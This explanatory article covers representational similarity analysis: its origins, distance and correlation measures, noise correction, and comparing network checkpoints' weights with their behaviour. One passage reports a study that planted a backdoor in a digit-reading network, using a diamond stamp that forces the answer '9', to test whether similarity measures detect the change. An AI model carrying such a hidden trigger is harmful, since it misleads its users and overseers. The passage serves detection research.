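# Representational similarity analysis as a test of whether a system's structure and behaviour match

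## What does it mean to compare a system's structure with its behaviour?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for comparing two descriptions of the same set of things when the descriptions have no units in common. A researcher measures how far apart the things are in each description, then correlates the two sets of distances. Neuroscientists named the method in 2008, when they wanted to compare recordings of brain activity with computer models, and psychologists and machine-learning researchers also use it. One use is to test whether what goes on inside a system agrees with what the system does.

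Artificial neural networks suit such a test well. They are programs built from many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the network's weights, and the numbers the units produce in response to an input are its activations. A researcher can read both exactly, which nobody can do for a brain, and can give the network the same input a thousand times.

A model's activations and answers can't be compared directly because they are different kinds of thing. Suppose one layer of a language model has 4,096 units. The layer produces 4,096 numbers when the model is given the word "cat", and the model outputs "no" when asked whether a cat has wheels. Subtracting one from the other makes no sense. They can't be directly correlated either, because a correlation needs two lists of equal length whose entries are paired, and the 311th activation has no matching answer.

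Even two records of the same kind may not correspond unit for unit. Unit 311 in one network may not do the same job as unit 311 in another, and Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, takes this variation as a reason to look for representations in patterns across many units rather than in single ones. Brain researchers face the same problem when they try to match the units of a model to the channels of a recording, such as single cells or voxels (the small cubes of tissue that a brain scanner measures). They can fit a mapping from one set to the other, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that such mappings can be hard to establish and generally require a separate set of experimental data.

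RSA avoids having to map one description onto the other by comparing the distances between items within each. The distance between "cat" and "dog" is a single number, whatever units the description uses. Every pair of words therefore has one distance from the activations and one from the answers, and the two sets of distances can be compared pair by pair.

### A worked example

A simple example uses a toy network with two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and four words: cat, dog, van and truck. Each word is an *item*, one of the things whose distances from each other the researcher measures in both descriptions. Items can also be pictures, sounds or saved states of the system.

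Suppose the network's two units produce the values (0, 0) for cat, (1, 0) for dog, (4, 3) for van and (4, 4) for truck. These eight numbers are a *structural description*, a record of what happens inside the system. A network's weights or a brain's wiring diagram would also be structural descriptions. The network then answers ten yes-or-no questions about each word, such as "Is it alive?" and "Does it have wheels?". The forty answers are a *behavioural description*, a record of what the system does. Other examples are choices, errors and test scores.

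The straight-line distances between the activations come out as follows:

| Activations | cat | dog | van | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| dog | 1.0 | 0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| van | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| truck | 5.7 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

For the behaviour, the distance between two words can be the number of questions, out of ten, on which the network's answers differ:

| Answers | cat | dog | van | truck |
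|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| van | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| truck | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Each table is a *dissimilarity matrix*, which holds the distance between every pair of items in one description. Neuroscientists call it a "representational dissimilarity matrix", or RDM. The diagonal is zero because each item's distance from itself is zero, and the two halves mirror each other, so four items give six separate distances. In both tables, cat–dog and van–truck are the closest pairs, dog–van comes next, and cat–truck is the farthest apart. The *RSA score* is the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of the two matrices, and here it is above 0.99.

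Real matrices are larger, and researchers fill them in various ways. For brain or model activity, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience* gives one common distance, 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns, which runs from 0 for perfectly correlated patterns to 2 for perfectly anticorrelated ones. For behaviour, it lists explicit dissimilarity judgements, how often people confuse two items, and reaction times in a choice task. The same page presents the matrix as a common format in which any two descriptions can be compared. Ten descriptions need ten matrices, whereas translating directly between them would need a mapping for each of the forty-five pairs.

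Comparing systems this way discards much of the information in their activations. Swapping the two hidden units of the toy network leaves the first table unchanged, and doubling all the activations doubles every distance, which leaves the correlation unchanged. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the matrix as a record of which distinctions among the items a representation emphasises and which it plays down. This record does not capture all of the representation's content. For example, four people from two families could produce the same table as the two animals and two vehicles, with two tight pairs far apart. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on whether the internal representations of different systems agree, makes the general point that methods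 of this kind leave open whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

Both matrices must contain the same items in the same order, because RSA relies on a correspondence between items. The researcher fixes this correspondence in advance, so the row for "cat" in one matrix goes with the row for "cat" in the other. It replaces the correspondence between units and answers, which nobody knows.

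### Where the method comes from

The idea of comparing relations came from psychology. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked how something in the mind could represent a shape without having that shape. They proposed that the relations among representations match the relations among the objects represented, and they called this match a second-order isomorphism. The internal representation of a square need not be square, for example, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. A first-order isomorphism would require each representation to resemble its own object. *Renewing the respect for similarity* objects that this only postpones the problem, since something would still have to make sense of the inner copy.

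Shepard and Chipman tested the idea on the outlines of American states. People judged how alike pairs of states were in shape, once from the names alone and once from drawings, and the two sets of judgements largely agreed. The researchers could therefore learn that people pictured Colorado as similar in shape to Oregon and unlike Florida without inspecting anyone's mental image. Psychologists still use this method. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared similarity judgements of photographs with separate judgements of sentences describing them. The two sets closely matched, and the sentence judgements predicted the brain responses of other people who looked at the scenes. Sentences and photographs can't be matched unit by unit, and neither can a system's activations and its answers, but the similarities within each set can still be compared.

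The statistics came from the study of disease. In 1967 Nathan Mantel wanted to know whether cases of an illness cluster, as they might if it spreads from person to person. Places and dates can't be compared directly, but one can compute how far apart every two cases are in space and in time, and then check whether cases that are close in space also tend to be close in time. *Mantel's test*, a guide to the procedure in a software package for disease mapping, gives the null hypothesis that the two kinds of distance are independent. To see what chance alone would produce, the analyst shuffles the dates across the places many times, as the related guide *Mantel's method* explains. This is called a permutation test. Biologists adopted the procedure to relate geographical, environmental and biological distances between populations.

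Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) brought these strands together and named the method in *Representational similarity analysis*. They wanted to connect brain-activity measurement, behavioural measurement and computational modelling, three branches of neuroscience that had trouble exchanging results. To demonstrate the method, they used scans of people looking at pictures of objects, taking activity patterns from early visual cortex, where the cortical processing of an image begins, and from the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. They compared the resulting matrices with those of models ranging from very simple to complex. They said the ideas had deep roots in psychology and neuroscience. The new part was a common framework in which a brain region, a model and a set of judgements could all be represented in the same form.

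### Inputs as items and snapshots as items

RSA can put two quite different questions to the same network, depending on what stands at the head of the rows.

In the *input design* the items are inputs and the system stays fixed. The toy network above is an example, where we ask whether two words that lie close together inside the model also get similar answers. Most published work takes this form. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that studies measuring agreement between two systems typically keep both systems static and give them the same stimuli. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* gives a simple version of the usual reasoning, which is that if the brain represents two images similarly, a good model of the brain should too. That study used 118 images, each defining one condition, so its matrix has 118 rows and 6,903 separate pairs.

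A positive result in the input design means that distinctions that are large inside the system tend to be large in its behaviour too. Because the researcher chooses which part of the inside to describe, the result also shows where the match occurs. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* correlated people's judgements of how similar objects are with two kinds of brain recording. In functional magnetic resonance imaging, which is good at locating activity, the match extended over large parts of the visual cortex and was strongest in the ventral temporal and lateral occipital areas. In magnetoencephalography, which is good at timing activity, the match was present as early as 80 to 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. The same judgements might not match activity elsewhere in the brain or at earlier times.

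What the comparison tests depends on whose behaviour goes into the second matrix. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* measured how far apart pairs of four-sided figures lay in the layers of neural networks, averaging over 1,296 combinations of orientation and size for each pair. It then correlated those distances with a matrix built from human participants' behaviour. A high correlation would mean that a network's internal structure resembles human perception. It would not show that this structure matches the network's own answers, which would have to be tested with a matrix built from those answers.

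In the *snapshot design*, the items being compared are instead snapshots of the system. A *snapshot* is the state of a system saved at one moment. For a network in training, it is a checkpoint, a file that holds all the weights after, say, 5,000 steps. Suppose a researcher saves a network at 20 points during training, which gives 190 pairs of checkpoints. The structural distance between two checkpoints is how far apart their weights are. To measure behavioural distance, the researcher gives every checkpoint the same 200 questions and counts how many answers differ between each pair. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the weights might change a lot and 60 answers might differ, while between steps 19,000 and 20,000 the weights might barely change and only three answers might differ.

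A positive result here means that checkpoints which differ more internally also tend to behave more differently. It describes how the system changed over training and doesn't show how the network arranges cats and vans at any one checkpoint. The items being compared are the checkpoints. The 200 questions are inputs used to measure them, and the results are reduced to one number for each pair of checkpoints. Mantel's problem is a closer precedent for this design than Shepard and Chipman's, because a checkpoint has one set of weights and one set of answers, just as a case of disease has one place and one date. Unlike the words in a list, however, checkpoints come in an order, so two that are far apart in training may differ both internally and in behaviour for that reason alone.

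The input and snapshot designs are easy to confuse when an analysis involves time. An analysis uses the snapshot design only if checkpoints label the rows of its matrix. In the study with 118 image conditions, the researchers computed a new matrix from the magnetic recordings for every millisecond, but the rows were still images, so they were repeating the input design many times. A researcher who builds a matrix of words at each of 20 checkpoints and plots how the RSA score rises during training is also repeating the input design.

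A high score in one design does not guarantee a high score in the other. Suppose a network's arrangement of words matches its answers well at every checkpoint, but its hidden units are reordered between checkpoints, with each unit keeping its connections. The input design would give a high score every time. The snapshot design could give a score near zero, because the weights would change a great deal while the answers stayed the same. The snapshot design could also give a high score when the input design gives a low one. For example, large changes in the weights might go with large changes in the answers throughout training, even though the layer under study arranges pictures by brightness and the network's answers depend on what the pictures show.

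## How is the score calculated?

The calculation has the same five steps whether the items are words, pictures or snapshots:

1. Choose n items.
2. Measure every item in both descriptions, so that each has, for example, a list of activations and a list of answers.
3. Within each description, compute the distance between every two items. Each of the n items pairs with n − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 distances.
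4. Copy the distances from one triangle of each matrix, above or below the diagonal, into a list. The pairs must come in the same order in both lists.
5. Correlate the two lists.

Marvin Theiss goes through these steps in his 2024 tutorial *Representational similarity analysis*, using networks that recognise images. He gives 100 photographs to a network called AlexNet and records the 4,096 activations of its second-to-last layer for each one. He then uses the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between two lists of activations x and y:

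d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … )

The sum runs over all 4,096 units. The distance between the first two photographs is 79.44, which is meaningful only in comparison with the other 4,949 distances. Theiss does the same for three more networks, whose layers produce 2,048, 4,096 and 768 numbers per photograph. Every network gets a 100-by-100 matrix, so layers of different sizes can be compared. He compares the networks only with each other, but comparing a network with its behaviour uses the same arithmetic.

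### A worked example with four snapshots

Suppose a researcher compares the weights and the answers of four snapshots, counting differing answers as a share of all the questions. Four snapshots give 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs:

| Pair | Structural distance | Behavioural distance | Structural rank | Behavioural rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
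| 3–4 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1–3 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2–4 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1–4 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The ranks number the distances from smallest to largest. Only the two smallest swap places: snapshots 1 and 2 are the closest pair in structure, while 2 and 3 are the closest in behaviour. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), turns this near-agreement into a score. When a list contains no equal distances, the formula is

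ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (N(N² − 1))

where N is the number of distances. N is 6 here and not 4, because the correlation runs over pairs of snapshots. The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943.

A score of 1 means that the two lists have exactly the same order, and a score of −1 means that they have opposite orders. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) points out that flipping the sign of every distance in any dissimilarity matrix and adding a large enough constant produces a perfectly opposed matrix, so negative scores are possible. In practice, scores tend to be positive even for very different representations, because physically very similar inputs tend to be close together in all of them. The score of 0.943 is high, but it is based on only six distances, and dropping one snapshot would leave three.

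### Why the diagonal stays out

Using both triangles of each matrix would not change the correlation, but it would make six measurements look like twelve.

Including the diagonal changes the correlation. Its zeros add a cluster of points at the origin of a plot of behavioural against structural distance, well away from the real distances. A line from that cluster to the other points fits well even when the real distances are unrelated.

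The four snapshots show how large the effect can be. If the behavioural distances are rearranged to read 0.27, 0.35, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.24 down the table, their ordinary (Pearson) correlation with the structural distances is 0.00. Including the four diagonal zeros from each matrix raises it to 0.90. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) demonstrated this error in a simulation where unrelated data sets produced convincing correlations. It also argued that the error may have affected a 2016 study by Coggan and colleagues on how far simple image properties explain the responses of the ventral temporal cortex to different categories of object.

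If the researcher measures every item twice, the diagonal can hold the distance between the two measurements of each item. Large values suggest that the measurements are unreliable. The researcher still has to leave the diagonal out of the correlation.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, which need not pass through zero. It uses the sizes of the distances and assumes that equal steps in structural distance go with equal steps in behavioural distance. For the four snapshots, r is 0.942, almost the same as ρ.

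The two coefficients differ more when the relation is curved. This can easily happen with behaviour, because two snapshots can't differ on more than 100% of the questions, while their weights can keep moving apart. Suppose the six structural distances were 1, 3, 4, 12, 15 and 16, and the shares of differing answers were 0.50, 0.80, 0.88, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. A larger difference in structure always goes with a larger difference in behaviour, so ρ is 1. Pearson's r is only 0.83, because the shares level off near 1.00 while the structural distances keep growing.

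Spearman's ρ uses only the order of the distances, so squaring every distance, or applying any other transformation that preserves the order, leaves it unchanged. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note in *Representational geometry* that researchers often choose it when they can't assume a linear relation, for instance when they compare brain scans with something else. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* also uses it, to compare human similarity judgements with the internal representations of networks, and gives as the reason that it does not depend on scale. Pearson's r does not depend on scale either, but unlike Spearman's ρ it can change under a nonlinear transformation that preserves the order.

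However, ranks discard the sizes of the differences. In the snapshot example, the swap would lower the score by the same amount if the two behavioural distances were 0.2001 and 0.2000. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) accordingly describes rank correlation as robust but sometimes statistically less powerful.

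Kendall's τ (tau) also uses only the order of the distances. It checks, for every pair of distances, whether the same one is larger in both descriptions. Six distances give 15 pairs. For the snapshots, the order matches in 14 pairs and is reversed in one. The version called τa is the number of matches minus the number of reversals, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. This is lower than ρ for the same data, so a τ from one study should not be compared directly with a ρ from another.

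Kendall's τa is useful when a matrix contains equal distances, or ties. Ties are common in behavioural data, since ten yes-or-no questions allow only eleven different distances. They also arise when a researcher compares a measured matrix with one that a theory predicts. For example, a theory that only separates animals from vehicles predicts the same small distance for every pair within a category and the same large distance for every pair across categories.

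Take the words cat, dog, van and truck again, and suppose that the measured distances rank cat–dog first, van–truck second, and the four animal–vehicle pairs third to sixth. The category theory gets the broad division right and predicts ties everywhere else. A more detailed theory gets the same division right, and also correctly puts cat–dog below van–truck. It gives the four remaining pairs the ranks 5, 3, 6 and 4, which is right in three of the six comparisons among them and wrong in the other three. The scores are:

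| Coefficient | Category theory | Detailed theory |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Kendall's τa | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| ρa | 0.69 | 0.71 |

On balance, the detailed theory makes one more correct prediction, but Spearman's ρ is higher for the theory that doesn't answer the question. For this reason, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* used τa to compare computer models of vision with activity in a part of the brain that helps to recognise objects. In simulated data, Nili and colleagues found that τa ranked the true model above every other candidate.

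The table's last row, ρa, is the average Spearman correlation one would get by breaking ties at random. It treats ties as fairly as τa and is much faster to compute. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* found that the rank coefficients otherwise perform similarly and recommends ρa.

### Rotating or rescaling the space

Rotating all the activations together does not change the Euclidean distances between them. In mathematical terms, a rotation multiplies every list of activations by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, the one that leaves a vector as it was. The squared distance between two rotated items is therefore

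‖Qx − Qy‖² = (x − y)ᵀQᵀQ(x − y) = (x − y)ᵀ(x − y) = ‖x − y‖²

In the toy network, dog was at (1, 0) and van at (4, 3). A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−3, 4). The difference between them changes from (3, 3) to (−3, 3), but its length stays √18, about 4.2. Reflections and reorderings of the units also satisfy QᵀQ = I, which is why swapping the two hidden units had no effect.

Multiplying every activation by the same positive number c multiplies every distance by c: ‖cx − cy‖ = c‖x − y‖. This leaves all three correlations unchanged. In *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) want every method of comparing matrices to be unaffected by such scaling, because the overall strength of a signal often varies between people, recording sessions and instruments.

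The rescaling has to be uniform. If only the second hidden unit becomes ten times as active, the distance between van and truck grows from 1 to 10, while the distance between cat and dog stays at 1. The rotation also has to be the same for every item, so reordering a network's hidden units between checkpoints changes the distances between the checkpoints' weights.

### Why noise makes distances too large

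Measurement error makes items look farther apart than they are. Brain recordings contain such error, and so do answers that a language model produces by random sampling, but a network's stored weights do not. Suppose two identical checkpoints each answer "yes" to a question half the time. If the researcher samples one answer from each, the answers will differ half the time, although the true distance between the checkpoints is zero.

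The reason is that squaring an error always gives a positive number. Let δ be the true difference between two items on one unit and e the error in measuring it. The squared measured difference is

(δ + e)² = δ² + 2δe + e²

Squaring a measured difference d + e, where d is the true difference and e is the measurement error, gives d² + 2de + e². If the error is zero on average, 2de averages to zero, but e² does not because it can't be negative. For example, if the true difference is 2 and the measurement gives 1 or 3 with equal probability, the squares are 1 and 9, which average 5 instead of the true 4. Averaging several measurements before squaring reduces this bias but does not remove it. Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that, with M independent measurements, the expected squared distance exceeds the true one by the variance of the measured difference divided by M.

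This bias does not affect a correlation if it is the same for every pair, since adding a constant to all the squared distances changes neither r nor their order. An uneven bias can distort the correlation. If the researcher measures one item fewer times than the others, all of that item's distances come out too large. If the errors for two items are positively correlated, for example because a scanner recorded them in succession, the distance between those two comes out too small compared with the rest.

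Cross-validated distances remove the bias. Instead of squaring a difference, the researcher multiplies the difference found in one round of measurement by the difference found in another, independent round:

(δ + e₁)(δ + e₂) = δ² + δe₁ + δe₂ + e₁e₂

The errors e₁ and e₂ are independent, so their product is positive as often as it is negative in a case like the one above, and every term except δ² averages to zero. In that example, the four equally likely products are 1 × 1, 1 × 3, 3 × 1 and 3 × 3, which average to the correct value, 4.

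The most common version in brain research is the *crossnobis* distance, short for cross-validated Mahalanobis. For items a and b measured in M rounds, it is

d(a, b) = [1 / (M(M − 1))] × Σ (aₘ − bₘ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (aₙ − bₙ)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different rounds m and n. S is the noise covariance matrix, which records how noisy each unit or voxel is and how far their errors go together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to noisy voxels and to voxels that share the same errors. Without S⁻¹ the formula gives the cross-validated squared Euclidean distance. Diedrichsen and colleagues also divide by the number of voxels, so that brain regions of different sizes are comparable.

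Researchers have to estimate S from the data, and the estimate has no inverse when there are more voxels than observations. They usually solve this by shrinking the covariances between voxels towards zero. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* found that dividing each voxel by its own noise level was always better than no correction, and that also using the covariances sometimes helped and never hurt. It bases its choice of crossnobis on *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016), which compared the reliability of several kinds of distance.

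Cross-validation makes the estimates noisier because it leaves out the products of each round with itself and so uses less of the data. The part of the variance that comes from noise alone grows by a factor of M/(M − 1), where M is the number of rounds, so it doubles with two rounds but rises by only 11% with ten. Some estimates will also be negative, which is impossible for a true distance. Van den Bosch and colleagues advise keeping the negative values, because replacing them with zeros would bring the bias back.

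Whether cross-validating the distances is worthwhile depends on the noise. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated recordings of four conditions that contained only noise, with a slight correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions. They then compared two theories, one that grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and one that grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Each should have fitted better half the time. With ordinary distances and Pearson's r, the theory that grouped neighbours fitted better about 77% of the time. With cross-validated distances, it did so 50% of the time. When the simulated data contained a real pattern, cross-validated distances identified the right theory more often as long as there were more than two rounds of measurement. But when the noise was independent in every condition, ordinary distances did better throughout.

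### Current practice

Van den Bosch and colleagues built these methods into rsatoolbox, a free Python package. Besides the correlations above, it offers the cosine similarity, which is Pearson's r without subtracting each list's mean. The cosine therefore treats zero as a meaningful distance and suits hypotheses that predict ratios, such as one distance being twice another. High values can be misleading. The cosine for the four snapshots is 0.998, but comparing the behavioural distances with a matrix in which all distances are equal still gives 0.978.

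The package also has "whitened" versions of the cosine and of Pearson's r, which correct for the measurement error shared by distances that have an item in common. If snapshot 1 is badly measured, the distances 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4 will all be off, but an ordinary correlation treats them as independent evidence. Whitening usually improves the comparison, but not always. Diedrichsen and colleagues concluded from simulations that it often helps a great deal and never makes the comparison worse. In recordings from the visual cortex of mice, however, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* found that whitened measures did better on average but unwhitened ones did a little better for some areas.

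To choose among the options, van den Bosch and colleagues ask whether the hypothesis predicts ratios or only an order, whether the measurement errors are independent and equally large for all items, and whether there are repeated measurements. Their recommendations are:

| Errors independent and equal? | Repeated measurements? | Hypothesis predicts only an order | Hypothesis predicts ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
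| Yes | Yes | Mahalanobis distance, ρa | Crossnobis, whitened cosine; or Mahalanobis, whitened Pearson |
| Yes | No | Mahalanobis distance, ρa | Mahalanobis distance, linear CKA |
| No | Yes | Crossnobis, ρa | Crossnobis, whitened cosine |
| No | No | Change the experiment | Change the experiment |

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a related score that compares matrices of similarities instead of distances. Diedrichsen and colleagues proved that linear CKA equals the whitened cosine of ordinary squared Euclidean distances when the noise is independent and equal.

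There is no general reason why doubling the change in weights should double the number of changed answers, so a researcher comparing snapshots can seldom justify predicting ratios. ρa is therefore usually the better choice. Ordinary Euclidean distances are enough for the weights, which contain no measurement error. Cross-validated distances are safer for sampled answers, because a snapshot that answers "yes" half the time gives noisier data than one that almost always gives the same answer. In the four-snapshot example, neither list contains ties, so ρa equals Spearman's ρ, 0.943.

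## Which measures of structure and behaviour should be used?

An RSA score depends on how the researcher calculates the distances in the two matrices. In the input design, the researcher mostly chooses a layer and a distance formula. The snapshot design requires more choices because each item is a whole network, and two networks can be similar in one respect and different in another.

### Distances between weights

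The most direct structural distance between two snapshots is the straight-line distance between their weights, but different weights can compute the same function. For example, a small network might have one input, two hidden units and one output, with weights of 1 and 2 into the hidden units and 3 and 5 from them to the output. Swapping the two hidden units changes the list of weights from (1, 2, 3, 5) to (2, 1, 5, 3), a distance of √10, or about 3.2, yet the network still gives the same output for every input. Raising the last weight in the original list from 5 to 6 is a distance of only 1, but it changes the network's outputs.

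Rescaling the weights is another such change. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying the weight into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weight out of it by 10 does not change the network's answers. Doing this to the first hidden unit changes its weights from 1 and 3 to 10 and 0.3, a distance of 9.4.

Two networks trained from different random starting points will usually have their units in different orders, so the distance between their weights means little. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, point out that comparing weights directly might still work within a single training run, because a training step does not reshuffle the units. Weight distance is therefore a reasonable starting point for comparing checkpoints from one run, although it can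 still miss a good deal.

### Distances between activations

The researcher can instead give every snapshot the same inputs and compare the activations. Subtracting them unit by unit brings back the problem of reordered units, but CKA and Procrustes distance, both defined below, avoid it.

Activation distances also depend on the inputs. If every test photograph was taken in daylight, a change in how the network processes night photographs may not affect the distance. The inputs should therefore cover the situations in which the researcher measures behaviour. Otherwise, a low RSA score may only mean that the two matrices describe the network in different situations.

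### Comparing weights by the function they compute

*Tensor similarity*, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced, avoids both problems for a restricted class of networks. These networks multiply numbers together where ordinary ones apply an activation function. Their basic component, a bilinear layer, computes

output = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

where x is the input, L, R and D are matrices of weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Every output is a polynomial in the inputs, and its coefficients can be calculated from the weights.

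For example, a layer with two inputs can compute x₁x₂ in two ways. L can pick out x₁ and R can pick out x₂, or the other way round. The weights in L and R are then (1, 0, 0, 1) in one case and (0, 1, 1, 0) in the other. The cosine between these lists is 0, as if the layers had nothing in common. Tensor similarity first arranges the coefficients in a table, with one row and one column for each input:

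| | Coefficients | After averaging with the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| L picks x₁, R picks x₂ | (0, 1), (0, 0) | (0, ½), (½, 0) |
| L picks x₂, R picks x₁ | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, ½), (½, 0) |

Averaging each table with its mirror image makes the two tables identical, so their cosine is 1. The same principle applies to polynomials of higher degree, which need tables with more than two dimensions, called tensors. The similarity is 1 only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. For deep networks the full tensor would be too large to store, so the algorithm works through the layers one at a time.

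Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity on a small language model with two layers and about 2.9 million weights. They saved 101 checkpoints over 20,000 training steps and computed the similarity of every two checkpoints in five ways. The older measures, which compared raw weights, activations or outputs, separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Tensor similarity divided the run into distinct periods with sharp transitions between them. Nobody knows where the true boundaries are, but a rough measure of how well the model had learned common short sequences of text kept changing through most of training, so the older measures probably missed real changes. If the distances between later checkpoints are almost all the same, RSA has little variation to correlate with behaviour.

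In another experiment the researchers knew what had changed. They trained a network to read house numbers and then gave it a backdoor, a hidden response to a special trigger. It learned to read any image stamped with a small black diamond as a 9, and did so 96% of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. For each measure, the researchers took the average similarity of checkpoints on the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity of checkpoints on opposite sides. A larger difference means a clearer separation:

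| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Outputs on stamped images gave the clearest separation, but that comparison required already knowing about the diamond. Restricting tensor similarity to one output also worked when the researchers removed the digit 9 from the training data. For the output "9", the resulting checkpoints resembled those saved before the network had been trained on any 9s.

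Tensor similarity does not apply to most current networks, because their activation functions are not polynomials. In the version used here, it equals the similarity of the two networks' outputs averaged over random, normally distributed inputs. Correlating it with the networks' answers therefore compares two measures of behaviour, rather than structure with behaviour. A high score would suggest that the test questions reflect the function as a whole, but would give little evidence of how the network is organised inside.

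### Measuring behaviour

A common behavioural distance is the accuracy gap, the difference between two snapshots' shares of correct answers. It is easy to compute but discards almost everything about the answers. If one snapshot answers questions 1 to 80 of a 100-question test correctly and another answers questions 21 to 100 correctly, both score 80% and the gap is zero, yet their answers differ on 40 questions.

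Accuracy can also stop changing while the network is still changing. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Its accuracy on new problems jumped from chance to perfect, but the network kept reorganising until near the end of training. The differences in accuracy between checkpoints saved after the jump would therefore be close to zero.

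The choice of behavioural measure can decide whether structure and behaviour appear to match. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, trained sets of networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They measured how alike two networks were inside by correlating their input-by-input distances, as in ordinary RSA. They then checked whether networks that were less alike inside also differed more in accuracy or in their outputs. These are the correlations for one network of each kind, where a positive number means that they did:

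| Network | Accuracy gap | Difference between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE (graphs) | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| BERT (language) | −0.23 | 0.44 |
| ResNet18 (images) | 0.06 | 0.12 |

For BERT, a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed a moderate match.

*Disagreement* is the share of inputs on which two snapshots give different answers. It would be 40% in the example with 100 questions. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such measures, explains that the possible range of disagreement depends on the snapshots' error rates. If the error rates are e₁ and e₂, disagreement must be between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂. Two snapshots that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of the questions, compared with only 4% for two that are each right 98% of the time. Behavioural distances therefore tend to shrink as training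 reduces the number of errors.

A normalised version corrects for this by showing where the disagreement falls between its lowest and highest possible values. The 40% in the example becomes 1, the maximum. The raw figure is better for measuring how many answers changed, and the normalised one for checking whether two snapshots make the same mistakes.

Disagreement also leaves out how confident the snapshots are. Suppose three snapshots give "yes" probabilities of 0.51, 0.49 and 0.99. The first two disagree, although they are almost identical, while the first and third agree. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares the probabilities themselves. For two lists of probabilities p and q with average m, it is

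JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. With natural logarithms, it is 0.0002 for the first two snapshots and 0.19 for the first and third. When the probabilities are available, this is usually the more informative measure. Many commercial models provide only their answers, and then disagreement is the practical choice.

Neither measure suits free text, where two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Researchers can instead use an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 10,000 prompts to 32 language models from six families. They turned each response into 4,096 numbers and, for each pair of models, averaged the distance between their responses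 to the same prompt. This average shows which models answer alike, while a table of benchmark scores would only have ranked them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini were the closest pair, at about 6.8, while GPT-2 was on average 88.5 away from the other models.

Such distances could reflect the embedding model more than the language models. Qiao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with three other embedding models, one of them 73 times smaller. The new distances correlated with the original ones at 0.92 to 0.93 across the 496 pairs of language models.

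Changing how responses are compared made more difference. The Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy uses only the distances among each model's own responses. It searches for the pairing of responses that makes the two sets of distances agree best, without using information about which responses answer the same prompt. Its correlation with the original distances was 0.77. When the prompts are known, the average distance is the better choice because it uses that information. However, if the models sample their answers at random, even two identical models will be some distance apart, which is the bias that cross-validated distances remove.

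### CKA and Procrustes distance

RSA compares distances, but researchers often use other methods of comparing two sets of activations in the same role. In the snapshot design, these methods can also provide the entries of the structural matrix. Each entry can be one minus the CKA between two snapshots, or the Procrustes distance between them.

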